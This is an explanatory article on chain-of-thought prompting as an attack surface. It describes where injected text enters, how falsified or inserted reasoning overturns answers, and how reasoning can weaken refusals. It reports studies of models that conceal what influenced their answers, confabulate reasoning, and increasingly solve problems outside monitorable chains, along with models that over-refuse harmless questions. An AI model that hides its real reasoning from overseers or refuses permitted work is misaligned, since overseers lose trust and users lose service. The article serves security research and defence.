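# Chain-of-thought prompting as a security surface: zero-shot, self-consistency and least-to-most methods

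## The four prompting methods and where an attacker can write

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps are called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) named the method and showed that it raised accuracy on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Developers have since trained their models to do this, and most leading models now write such steps even without being asked.

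The reasoning steps matter for security because the model produces each word from the text before it, including the words it has already written. A person who can influence the steps can therefore influence the answer.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. The prompt is the text present before the model starts. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Otherwise, the procedure picks at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. Repeated runs on the same prompt differ more at higher temperatures.

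Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write Pr(a | b) for the probability of a given b. In that notation, let I be the instruction, D the demonstrations (worked examples placed in the prompt for the model to imitate), q the question, r the rationale, meaning the chain of thought, and y the final answer. A model that reasons before it answers samples r and then y:

$$\Pr(r, y \mid I, D, q) = \Pr(r \mid I, D, q) \times \Pr(y \mid I, D, q, r)$$

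The first factor covers how the model writes the steps, and the second how it writes the answer. The second factor is conditioned on the prompt and r, regardless of who wrote r. If someone else supplies or alters the steps, the model computes its answer from that text in the same way.

### Four arrangements of model calls

The four methods need no further training. They differ in what goes into the prompt and how many times a program calls the model. A problem from Wei and colleagues can illustrate all four. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have? In their illustration, a model that had seen one example question with only its final answer replied 27. When the example also included the steps, the model gave the correct answer, 9.

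The second of those prompts is a short example of few-shot chain of thought. The full version has several demonstrations, each with a question, steps and an answer. Wei and colleagues wrote eight by hand, used the same eight for all but one of their arithmetic benchmarks, and made a single call with greedy decoding for each question. Every demonstration ends with "The answer is" and a value. The model copies this format, so a program can extract the answer. At the time, only models of about 100 billion parameters benefited from this method; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps.

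Zero-shot chain of thought omits the demonstrations. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) appended "Let's think step by step" to the question and called the model twice. The first call returns the steps. The second receives the question, the phrase and those steps, followed by a cue for the answer. They call the second prompt "self-augmented" because it includes the model's own output. The two calls carry out the equation above, and an ordinary program stores r between them.

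Self-consistency keeps the few-shot prompt and changes the sampling. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 chains per question at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, set the steps aside and returned the most frequent answer. For m chains with answers y₁ to yₘ, that is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(y_i = a)$$

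This form of the method counts matching answers, so it applies only where the answer comes from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. The vote can outweigh an error in one chain, but all m chains start from the same prompt.

Least-to-most prompting breaks a problem into easier sub-questions and has the model answer them in order. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wanted models to solve problems harder than those in the demonstrations. A decomposition call produces the list of sub-questions, and the program adds the original question at the end. The program then sends the model a prompt for each question on the list, containing fixed demonstrations, all the earlier sub-questions with the model's answers, and the next sub-question. A wrong early answer therefore stays in every later prompt.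 For some tasks, including school mathematics, Zhou and colleagues merged both stages into one call.

Here are the apples under each method. The few-shot reply follows Wei and colleagues' example, and the other replies are illustrations.

| Method | Call | Text the model receives | Text the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Only call | Eight demonstrations, then the apple question | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |
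| Zero-shot | Reasoning | The apple question and "Let's think step by step" | Lunch leaves 3 apples; 6 more make 9. |
| | Answer extraction | All of the above, the returned steps, and "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" | 9 |
| Self-consistency | m calls | The few-shot prompt, the same each time | m chains ending in, say, 9, 9, 27, 9 and 3; the program outputs 9 |
| Least-to-most | Decomposition | Demonstrations of splitting, then the apple question | How many apples are left after lunch? |
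| | First sub-question | Demonstrations of solving, the facts, the first sub-question | 23 − 20 = 3 |
| | Original question | All of the above, the returned answer, the original question | 3 + 6 = 9 |

Three of the methods have been tested on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In Kojima and colleagues' table, PaLM solved 17.9% of the problems when the demonstrations gave only answers, 43.0% with zero-shot chain of thought, 56.9% with few-shot chain of thought, and 74.4% when self-consistency was added to few-shot. Least-to-most prompting showed its advantage on a different task, joining the last letters of a list of words. Zhou and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 demonstrations with two and three words, then tested it on lists of twelve. It got 74.0% of the lists right with least-to-most prompting and 31.8% with few-shot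 chain of thought.

### From a phrase to a trained habit

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought without being asked. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described it as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick. The Decoder reported that OpenAI later told users of the series to leave the phrase out because the models had already learned the behaviour in training. Models not labelled as reasoning models changed too, which *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) attributes to training data rich in worked solutions. The paper also raises the possibility that explicit prompts for steps now get in the way.

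Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured the strength of this habit in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They told 29 open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) to give only the final answer and to show no working under any circumstances. On GSM8K, the models' replies still exceeded 16 tokens a third of the time, though some of these long replies only restated the question. When the researchers used a milder request for the answer alone, a language model acting as judge found at least one reasoning step in 63% of the long GSM8K replies.

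Ariel and colleagues came close to separating the effect of asking for step-by-step reasoning from the effect of the written steps when they tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition mathematics, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by only 2.7 points over asking for the answer alone. But even when asked for the answer alone, the model wrote long replies to 79% of the questions, and every long reply in a judged sample contained reasoning. So they also forced a direct answer by writing the opening of the reply themselves and stopping the model after 16 more tokens. Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 16.0 points over that baseline. The written steps therefore added much more than the request did, although starting a reply and cutting it short can itself change how some models answer.

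According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and reject requests to switch reasoning off. Smaller models vary. According to Anthropic's 2026 documentation, *Thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 return an error when asked to switch reasoning off, while Haiku 5.5 accepts the request at all but the highest effort settings. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists low, medium and high thinking levels for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but no way to turn thinking off.

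In 2022, an application had a chain of thought only if its builder asked for one. Now it usually has one even if the builder doesn't ask. The chain is often long, and the builder may be unable to read it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, gives the length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which the customer pays for but does not see. All three developers offer summaries of the reasoning instead.

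### Where text enters

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* gives messages from the application's developer priority over messages from the user, and it assigns the model's own output a third role, "assistant". Prompt injection is untrusted text in the input that the model acts on as if a trusted party had written it. Depending on the application, an attacker may be able to write in any of seven places.

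- The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) is the hardest for an outsider to reach. The risk there comes from an insider, or from a template that the developer copied from elsewhere.
- Demonstrations usually sit next to those instructions. A developer who collects them from a public dataset or from past user conversations lets other people write the pattern that the model will imitate. Zero-shot prompting has none to corrupt; least-to-most prompting has two sets, one for splitting and one for solving.
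- The question is open to any user. It can also contain text that the user pasted in from a third party without reading it closely.
- Retrieved documents are web pages, emails or files that a program fetches and adds to the prompt. OpenAI suggests a context section near the end of the developer message for extra information. Retrieved text that goes there arrives inside the message with the higher authority.
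- Tool output is what comes back when the model runs a search, a database query or a piece of code. It arrives partway through the work, and a reasoning model may reason again after each result.
- The reasoning itself can be an entry point if someone other than the model can edit it or write its beginning.
- Training data shape the model before any prompt exists. By tampering with them an attacker can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input.

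How much of the reasoning a caller can edit depends on the provider. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's program passes back unchanged on the next turn. If the visible text is left out, the server rebuilds the reasoning from the encrypted copy and ignores anything a caller has typed in the empty field. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, which covers older Claude models on Amazon's cloud, callers can't write the start of a reply or change the temperature while thinking is on. The temperature restriction removes one of the controls that self-consistency was designed around. Some other services let the caller begin the model's reply, and the forced answers in Ariel and colleagues' experiment depended on this. Anyone running an open-weight model can edit every token.

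These locks apply only to direct writing. A document or question can still influence the model's chain through the first factor of the equation. A simple case is a preemptive answer, which is already in the context before the model starts to reason.

### What attackers want, and how studies measure it

An attacker's simplest goal is a wrong answer, either any wrong answer or a particular one. Another is harmful compliance, where the model helps with something it would normally refuse. An attacker may also want to raise the victim's costs, since customers pay for each reasoning token. The last goal is to expose text meant to stay private, including the reasoning. Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought, and several of its models may refuse a request to reveal their reasoning in the reply.

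To measure wrong answers, studies report either accuracy with and without the attack or an attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Each study defines that goal itself, so the success rate for the same attack can vary widely. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without the attack and only 50 with it, all of them among the original 80. Accuracy has fallen by 30 points. If any wrong answer counts as success, the success rate is 50%. If the study counts only questions the model originally got right, the rate is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. If the attacker wanted one specific wrong answer per question and got it 20 times, the rate is 20%.

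Scoring rules also add noise to the results. Kojima and colleagues took the first number in the model's final reply as its answer and ignored anything after it. Ariel and colleagues asked for answers in a marked box, but a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model omitted the box in 31,129 of 38,251 direct replies on GSM8K. A strict scorer would count those replies as failures. An attack that only disrupts a model's formatting could therefore be mistaken for one that damages its reasoning.

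Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons of a model's accuracy with and without chain of thought. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the control condition, which was supposed to have no reasoning. When they forced models to answer directly instead of only asking them to, about one in five pairs of models switched order in how much they gained from chain of thought. A study that finds chain of thought makes an attack easier or harder has the same weakness unless the researchers checked what the model wrote in the control condition.

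## How far the answer depends on the written steps

Suppose a model working on the apple problem has written "23 − 20 = 3", and someone changes the 3 to a 4 before the model continues. The most likely next line is now "4 + 6 = 10". But the question is still in the context, so a model that can get 9 directly from it may answer 9 whatever the steps contain. The equation in the previous section does not determine how much the question and the steps each affect the answer.

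A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. It is post hoc if the model arrived at the answer before writing the steps. A post-hoc chain can still be faithful, as when a model writes out a sound derivation of an answer it could have given at once. A model can also depend heavily on a chain while using it in ways a reader would not guess. An attacker can change answers by altering the chain only if the model depends on it, whereas a defender who reads the chain to learn why the model gave its answer needs the chain to be faithful.

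### Editing the chain

One way to measure how far an answer depends on the chain of thought is to alter the chain and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They sampled 100 chains per question, most of them three to six sentences long. In one test, they cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there.

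In one of their questions, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must find the share of the population that has at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, the correct option. When the rewritten sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model used the altered figure, even though the correct one was still in the question. It got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

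Lanham and colleagues scored each task by plotting how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the chain they had left intact, then taking the area above the curve. A score of zero means the edits never changed the answer. AQuA, a set of algebra problems, scored 0.44 when the chain was truncated and 0.52 when mistakes were added. ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, scored 0.02 and 0.07. This may be because the model had less need of a chain on ARC Easy, where it got 96% of the questions right without one, compared with 28% on AQuA.

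The accuracy gained from a chain of thought doesn't reliably show how much the answer depends on it. On LogiQA, a logic benchmark, the chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet the task had the second-highest scores for dependence. The chain changed many answers, but it made them wrong almost as often as it corrected them. A developer therefore can't assume that tampering with the written steps would do little harm just because they barely improve accuracy.

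Dependence also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, where the researchers could set the difficulty directly, larger models again depended less on the chain, and every model depended on it more when there were more numbers to add. The important factor seems to be whether a model can do the particular task without the steps.

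Editing tests are weakened by the fact that a truncated chain looks odd as well as lacking content. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined models that choose whether to intervene in a situation or hold back. With the reasoning removed entirely, the base model intervened almost every time, which looks like strong dependence. The paper used neutral filler text to control for the change in format. Compared with filler, keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions modestly closer to those made with the full chain. Lanham and colleagues had earlier found that replacing the chain with dots gave no gain in accuracy over having no chain, so the extra tokens alone did not explain the benefit.

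*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets a stricter standard for showing that the answer depends on the written steps. Changing a relevant step should change the answer systematically, and meaningless text that allows the same amount of computation should not have the same effect as real steps. The answer should also not be fixed inside the model before the text reaches it. Testing this last condition requires looking inside the model.

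### Reading the answer before the first step

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the final answer in the activations at the last token before the chain began. They used five open-weight, non-reasoning models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. In four tasks with two possible answers each, the models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from premises about order, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

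Their method, called a probe, is simple. On 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations that preceded a "yes" and those that preceded a "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely the activations for a new question point in the direction **w**, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The researchers scored the probe by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The probe scored at least 0.98 on every model for anachronisms and social judgements, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for deductions.

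Cox and colleagues also edited chains. For each model and task they took 50 correct answers and replaced the chain either with dots or with a minimally altered version that implied the opposite answer. Here are their results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest model:

| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removing the chain | Answers changed by falsifying the chain |
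|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Deductions | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Social judgements | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

The anachronism results matter most for security. The model did not need the chain, and its answer could be read before the chain was written, yet a false chain overturned 70% of its correct answers. The other four models changed 52% to 78% of their correct answers. Cox and colleagues conclude that the model forms an answer early but holds it "defeasibly", so contrary reasoning can override it. A test that only removes the chain would not detect this risk.

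The sports figure for removing the written steps looks unreliable. With two options per question, random guessing would change about half the answers, close to the 52% reported, yet the same model got 77.8% right when asked for the answer alone. The dots probably disrupted the model, which is the format problem that *Why2Speak* describes.

A probe may detect an answer that the model doesn't use. To test whether the models used it, Cox and colleagues steered them by adding a multiple of **w** to the activations at every token after the prompt, pushing each correct yes-or-no answer toward its opposite. For comparison, they also steered with equal strength in random directions at right angles to **w**. Steering along **w** flipped more answers in every case, and the difference was greatest in the larger models.

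The reasoning changed along with the answers, and Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the chains. In some, the model invented a fact to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which they call confabulation. In others, the facts were right but the conclusion contradicted them. For example, the model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were. A third group had both false facts and a conclusion that did not follow from them.

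This third, incoherent group was the largest. The researchers rechecked a random sample of 200 classifications, in which the first pass had labelled 108 chains incoherent, 47 confabulated, 40 correct in their facts but not their conclusion, and 5 sound. Incoherence grew more common as the push got stronger. Confabulation is still the worst case for a reviewer, because the argument is coherent and only checking the facts would expose it.

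The experiment does not show where the steering acted. Because the steering continued through the final answer, it may have flipped some answers by influencing the last words directly, without changing anything the model had computed beforehand. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

### Reasoning models and corrupted steps

When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model, the probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that reasoning models do more of the computation that determines the answer inside the chain, but this is a guess from one model and one steering method. If it is right, a corrupted chain might do more damage in these models.

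A model's final answer mostly does not depend on the written steps when the problem has a checkable answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took chains that nine open-weight reasoning models had written for mathematics, science and logic problems. They interfered at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, then let the same model continue. The edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated chain. The models usually still reached the correct answer. Even after five wrong steps, with reasoning between them, the two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy.

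The models recovered by writing more. After an edit, they often expressed doubt with a word such as "wait", then found the problem and corrected it. The final answer may still have depended on the chain, which now included the correction. Paraphrasing the chain without changing its content caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. Normally about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, but after a paraphrase under 8% did, as the models continued in the more assured style of the rewritten text.

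The ability of the model continuing the chain also mattered. When QwQ-32B took over a chain begun by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it reached the right answer on about 97% of problems, by majority over eight attempts. When the small model took over from QwQ-32B, the figure was 67%. All these results come from problems that every model had already solved, so they are weak evidence about questions at the edge of a model's ability, where the model may have no spare capacity to notice a mistake.

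Inserted reasoning changes a model's answer much more easily when the question has no correct answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They chose 50 questions for which the models almost always named one particular item, such as Einstein for the scientists question. They then inserted into the model's reasoning a decision to omit that item, with either a hostile or a plausible justification. The item had originally appeared in more than 99% of lists. The insertion reduced that share by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the justification.

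A model that keeps working on a mathematics problem may notice a wrong step because it conflicts with the question, but a request for a list of great scientists contains nothing that conflicts with leaving Einstein out. The text inserted in the Einstein experiment also stated a decision, whereas the wrong mathematical steps stated facts. Applications that rank candidates, recommend products or summarise opinions are closer to the Einstein experiment, so results from mathematics benchmarks may make them look safer than they are.

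### Influences that the chain leaves out

A chain can also look normal when something else determines the answer, as *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed. As Lanham and colleagues describe the experiment, demonstrations in the prompt biased the model toward a particular answer. The model gave that answer, but its steps gave a different explanation and did not mention the biasing material.

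Reasoning models also often fail to disclose what influenced their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints into benchmark questions and checked whether the models disclosed using them. According to Cox and colleagues, the models did so in less than 20% of samples. Hao and colleagues asked their models why the expected item was missing. The share of replies that acknowledged the inserted reasoning ranged from 1% for Qwen3-8B with the hostile justification to 71% for Qwen3-235B with the plausible one. These rates are lower bounds, because a reply counted only if it restated the inserted reason and attributed it to the model's own decision. The other replies typically offered an unrelated reason, such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields.

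Even when the relevant step is in the chain, a reader may not be able to identify it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the links between steps expressed in the text with links measured inside QwQ-32B. It measured the internal links by blocking the model's access to one step and recording how the probabilities of later steps changed. These links predicted the expressed ones no better than linking each step to its nearest neighbours did. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found signs that the first and last steps have special influence, which fits von Recum and colleagues' finding that early edits do the most damage.

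### Two risks in one system

Someone can corrupt an answer by corrupting the chain it depends on, but when the answer doesn't depend on the chain, a clean chain is weak evidence that the answer came from clean reasoning. The same model can have both weaknesses. For Gemma 2 9B, the chain added 24 points of accuracy on deductions, so losing or corrupting the steps puts correct answers at risk. On social judgements, the chain added no accuracy, and the answer could be read almost perfectly before the model wrote its first word, so a reviewer would learn little from the steps. On anachronisms, the model had both weaknesses at once.

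As models improve, they can solve harder problems without writing out their steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability. According to a Chinese news report on its tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes at most for earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's limit on a broader set of tasks at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and cites AISI's mathematics figure as 30. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that base models that predict text better also reason better without a chain. They expect monitoring through the chain to become harder as models advance.

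Each such improvement enlarges the set of questions for which a clean chain proves little. A corrupted chain may still change the answers to those questions, as the anachronism results show. To learn which risk applies to an application, a developer has to test the application's own questions with the chain removed and again with the chain falsified.

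## Zero-shot prompting: what asking for steps does to refusals and bias

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt can change which requests a model refuses and how it answers questions about social groups. The phrase adds no facts and asks for nothing harmful, and a developer may include it only to improve arithmetic. In 2022 it made one OpenAI model far less safe, and studies of later reasoning models have found both increases and decreases in safety.

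### The 2022 experiment

Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3 models with and without the phrase. When they included it, they followed Kojima and colleagues' two-call procedure. They sampled five completions per question in each condition at a temperature of 0.7.

Shaikh and colleagues tested for stereotypes with three existing benchmarks, using 1,508 items each from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet and 1,100 from BBQ. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet contain pairs of sentences, one repeating a stereotype and the other reversing it, and the model had to say which was more accurate. BBQ has questions about people where the text gives no basis for an answer beyond their group. Every item had a third option meaning "unknown", which was always correct, so accuracy was the share of items on which the model chose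 it.

To test refusals, they had a model generate 200 questions asking for help with racist, illegal or otherwise harmful behaviour. They labelled each reply by hand as encouraging or discouraging the behaviour.

| Model | Safe replies to harmful questions, asked directly | Safe replies with step-by-step prompting | Average change in stereotype accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 19% | 18% | −11 points |
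| text-davinci-002 | 19% | 15% | −18 points |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 25% | +2 points |

According to Shaikh and colleagues, text-davinci-003 was the same underlying model as text-davinci-002 with an improved form of reinforcement learning. That training raised the share of safe direct replies by 59 percentage points. When the models wrote steps first, the newer version's lead shrank to 10 points. The two older models gave few safe replies even when answering directly, so writing steps first could not lower their share by much.

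To see what went wrong, the researchers hand-coded 50 replies per benchmark in which reasoning steps had changed text-davinci-002's answer from harmless to harmful. In 45% of the stereotype cases, the chain explicitly used the difference between the groups as a reason. In the other 55%, it stated some facts and then jumped to the wrong answer. Of all the stereotype chains, 37% also invented information. One item offered two sentences about an American soldier recovering in hospital that differed only in the soldier's name, Mike or Chen Lang. The model wrote that the text showed Mike to be American but did not give Chen Lang's nationality.

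On the harmful questions, every chain of thought set out the harmful behaviour explicitly. About 13% expressed hesitation first but usually gave the harmful content anyway. When the model encouraged the behaviour both with and without steps, the reply with steps was more detailed.

Asking for steps generally hurt larger models more. In three sizes of an older GPT-3 series, it lowered scores by 6, 14 and 29 points on CrowS-Pairs, from smallest to largest, and by 4, 10 and 31 points on StereoSet. BBQ was an exception, as the two smaller models gained 15 and 21 points and the largest lost 5. The smallest open-weight Flan model gained 13 points on average, while larger ones generally lost about 5, and the loss levelled off with size.

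A fairness instruction helped by telling the model to treat people from different groups equally and to choose the unknown option when it lacked information. With this instruction, both newer models got at least 96% of the stereotype items right when asked to answer without steps. Asking for steps still lowered accuracy by about 12 points on average for text-davinci-002, but by only about 1 point for text-davinci-003. However, the instruction nearly gave away the answer, so this is better evidence that text-davinci-003 could follow a rule while reasoning than that its reasoning was fair.

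### Did reasoning sidestep the safety training?

Shaikh and colleagues hypothesized that safety training had shaped the models' direct answers without changing much underneath, so that writing steps let a model get around it. Their results support only part of this hypothesis. Consistent with it, text-davinci-003 did much worse on harmful questions when it wrote steps. But the same model became slightly more accurate on stereotypes when it wrote steps, so reasoning did not undo everything it had learned from safety training.

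The phrase itself may also have caused some of the damage. In this prompt format, "Let's think step by step" begins the model's reply. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, cite several studies showing that refusals in ordinary chat models depend heavily on the first few tokens of the reply. A reply that opens with the phrase is already past the point where a refusal would normally start. The phrase also leads naturally into a list of instructions when the question begins "How do I". Shaikh and colleagues did not test an equally cooperative opening without reasoning, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the opening from that of the reasoning.

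Later work on training also supports the hypothesis. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared open-weight chat models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with versions that developers had further trained to reason, mostly without any safety objective. On a set of harmful prompts, the safety score fell from 80% to 20% in models trained by distillation (learning from a stronger model's output). Stereotyped replies to neutral prompts rose from 4.9% to 10.5% with distillation and to 14.4% with reinforcement learning.

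However, models trained on written reasoning examples refused 83% of harmless questions about ethics, up from 0.5%, and distilled models leaked less private information than the originals. Reasoning training seems to have disrupted how the models decide whether to answer or refuse, sometimes making them too strict.

Kini and colleagues also explain how a model can change so much. They use KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let Q be the original model, P the reasoning version, x the prompt, r the chain and y the answer. The total change then splits into two parts:

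$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(r,y \mid x)\,\|\,Q(r,y \mid x)) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(r \mid x)\,\|\,Q(r \mid x)) + \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(y \mid x,r)\,\|\,Q(y \mid x,r))\right]$$

The model can change both in the chains it writes and in how it answers given a chain. A change in the chains alone can be enough to change its behavior. Small differences per token also add up over a long chain.

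Drift is only a rough warning sign. On ethics prompts, the model trained on reasoning examples had drifted by 410 units, compared with 19 for reinforcement learning and 27 for distillation, and its training method also produced the worst results. On prompts designed to draw out toxic text, the distilled model had drifted slightly further than the reinforcement-learning model, but toxicity rose only from 18% to 20% with distillation, compared with 31% with reinforcement learning. The drift figures come from one small model per method, while the toxicity figures are averages over several models, so the two may not match well.

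### Bias depends on the form of the question

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning et al., 2026) offers a reason why studies of reasoning and bias disagree. In some benchmarks, the model judges one group at a time, for example by deciding whether a school should hire Mary as a mathematics teacher. In others, it must choose between Mary and James. The researchers converted several benchmarks into both forms and tested ten open-weight models, sampling 25 replies per prompt. Asking for steps had little effect when the models judged one group at a time, but in forced comparisons it strengthened the bias and made the models' preferences more stable across rewordings of the question.

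The bias score, from −1 to 1, measures how much more often a model favoured one side than the other. With step-by-step prompting, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.77 for gender on one benchmark when it had to compare the options, and about 0.06 in absolute value when it judged each option separately. The difference disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to settle the question.

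All three stereotype tests in Shaikh and colleagues' 2022 study were comparisons, the form in which reasoning does the most harm. The tests offered an "unknown" option, but Marcuzzi and colleagues found that such an option only reduces how often a model takes a side, and the sides it does take are still skewed. Shaikh and colleagues also counted a stereotyped answer and its reverse as equally wrong, so some of the lost accuracy may come from models answering more readily rather than from stronger prejudice. *UtilityBench* (2026) found a similar tendency outside social questions. With thinking switched on, four models got more of the answerable questions right but also answered more questions that they should have declined.

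Reasoning has reduced bias in some models on an indirect test. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) asked models to match words with social groups, for example career and family words with men's and women's names. A score of 1 means every match followed the stereotype, and 0 means no overall bias. Averaged over 15 stereotypes, with 50 runs of each, reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, although these are different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score hardly changed.

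Llama 3.3 was the only model that Apsel and Jones prompted to reason, and its score was 0.46 in both conditions. The other models differed from Llama in both model family and how reasoning was elicited, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. Reasoning also did not reduce associations with non-social words, such as the negative tone of "cause". If reasoning had improved scores by making the models more careful in general, it would probably have reduced these associations as well as social bias. The developers' training about social bias seems more likely to explain the improvement. If so, reasoning in Claude and o3 applies that training, which is the opposite of what Shaikh and colleagues suspected in 2022.

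Their error types still occur, however. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) traced biased answers to reasoning chains that repeat a stereotype or bring in irrelevant information. It also found that the models performed worse with reasoning switched off entirely.

### Fewer successes, more detailed harm

Reasoning may make a model harder to misuse but more useful to someone who succeeds. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument formally. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals. Most studies count how often jailbreaks work, but a vague reply does less harm than a precise one.

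In their model, a text covers several topics. Each topic P has an inherent harmfulness f(P) and a level of detail h(P), and the harm of the whole text T is

$$H(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(P_k)\,h(P_k)$$

Suppose the model treats a response to a given prompt as safe to write. Let V be the probability that people would consider that response dangerous. The expected harm is V multiplied by the average harm of the dangerous responses. Reasoning affects these two factors differently.

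The first effect is protective. As the model reasons, it reclassifies some content as dangerous and stops treating it as safe. Suppose the reclassified content has total probability δ and a fraction R of it really is dangerous. If a is the probability of dangerous content that the model treats as safe, and b the probability of everything it treats as safe, the share changes from V = a/b to

$$V' = \frac{a - R\delta}{b - \delta}$$

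V′ is smaller than V exactly when R is greater than V, so reasoning helps if the content it rules out is more dangerous, on average, than the content it started with. Lu and colleagues assume this because safety training is meant to match human judgement. They also assume that reasoning does not otherwise change what the model is inclined to write.

The second effect is that reasoning adds detail, which raises h. Either effect can be larger. With invented numbers, if V falls from 0.4 to 0.3 while the average harm of the dangerous content rises by half, expected harm rises from 0.40 to 0.45 units.

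The experiments used 520 harmful instructions. Under existing attacks, reasoning models usually answered fewer of these than similar models without reasoning. Under one attack, o1 answered 59% and GPT-4o answered 69%. Under the strongest attack in the study, o1 answered 99.4% and GPT-4o answered 100%, so reasoning gave almost no protection. Adding a zero-shot request for steps also reduced the share of instructions answered by every model tested.

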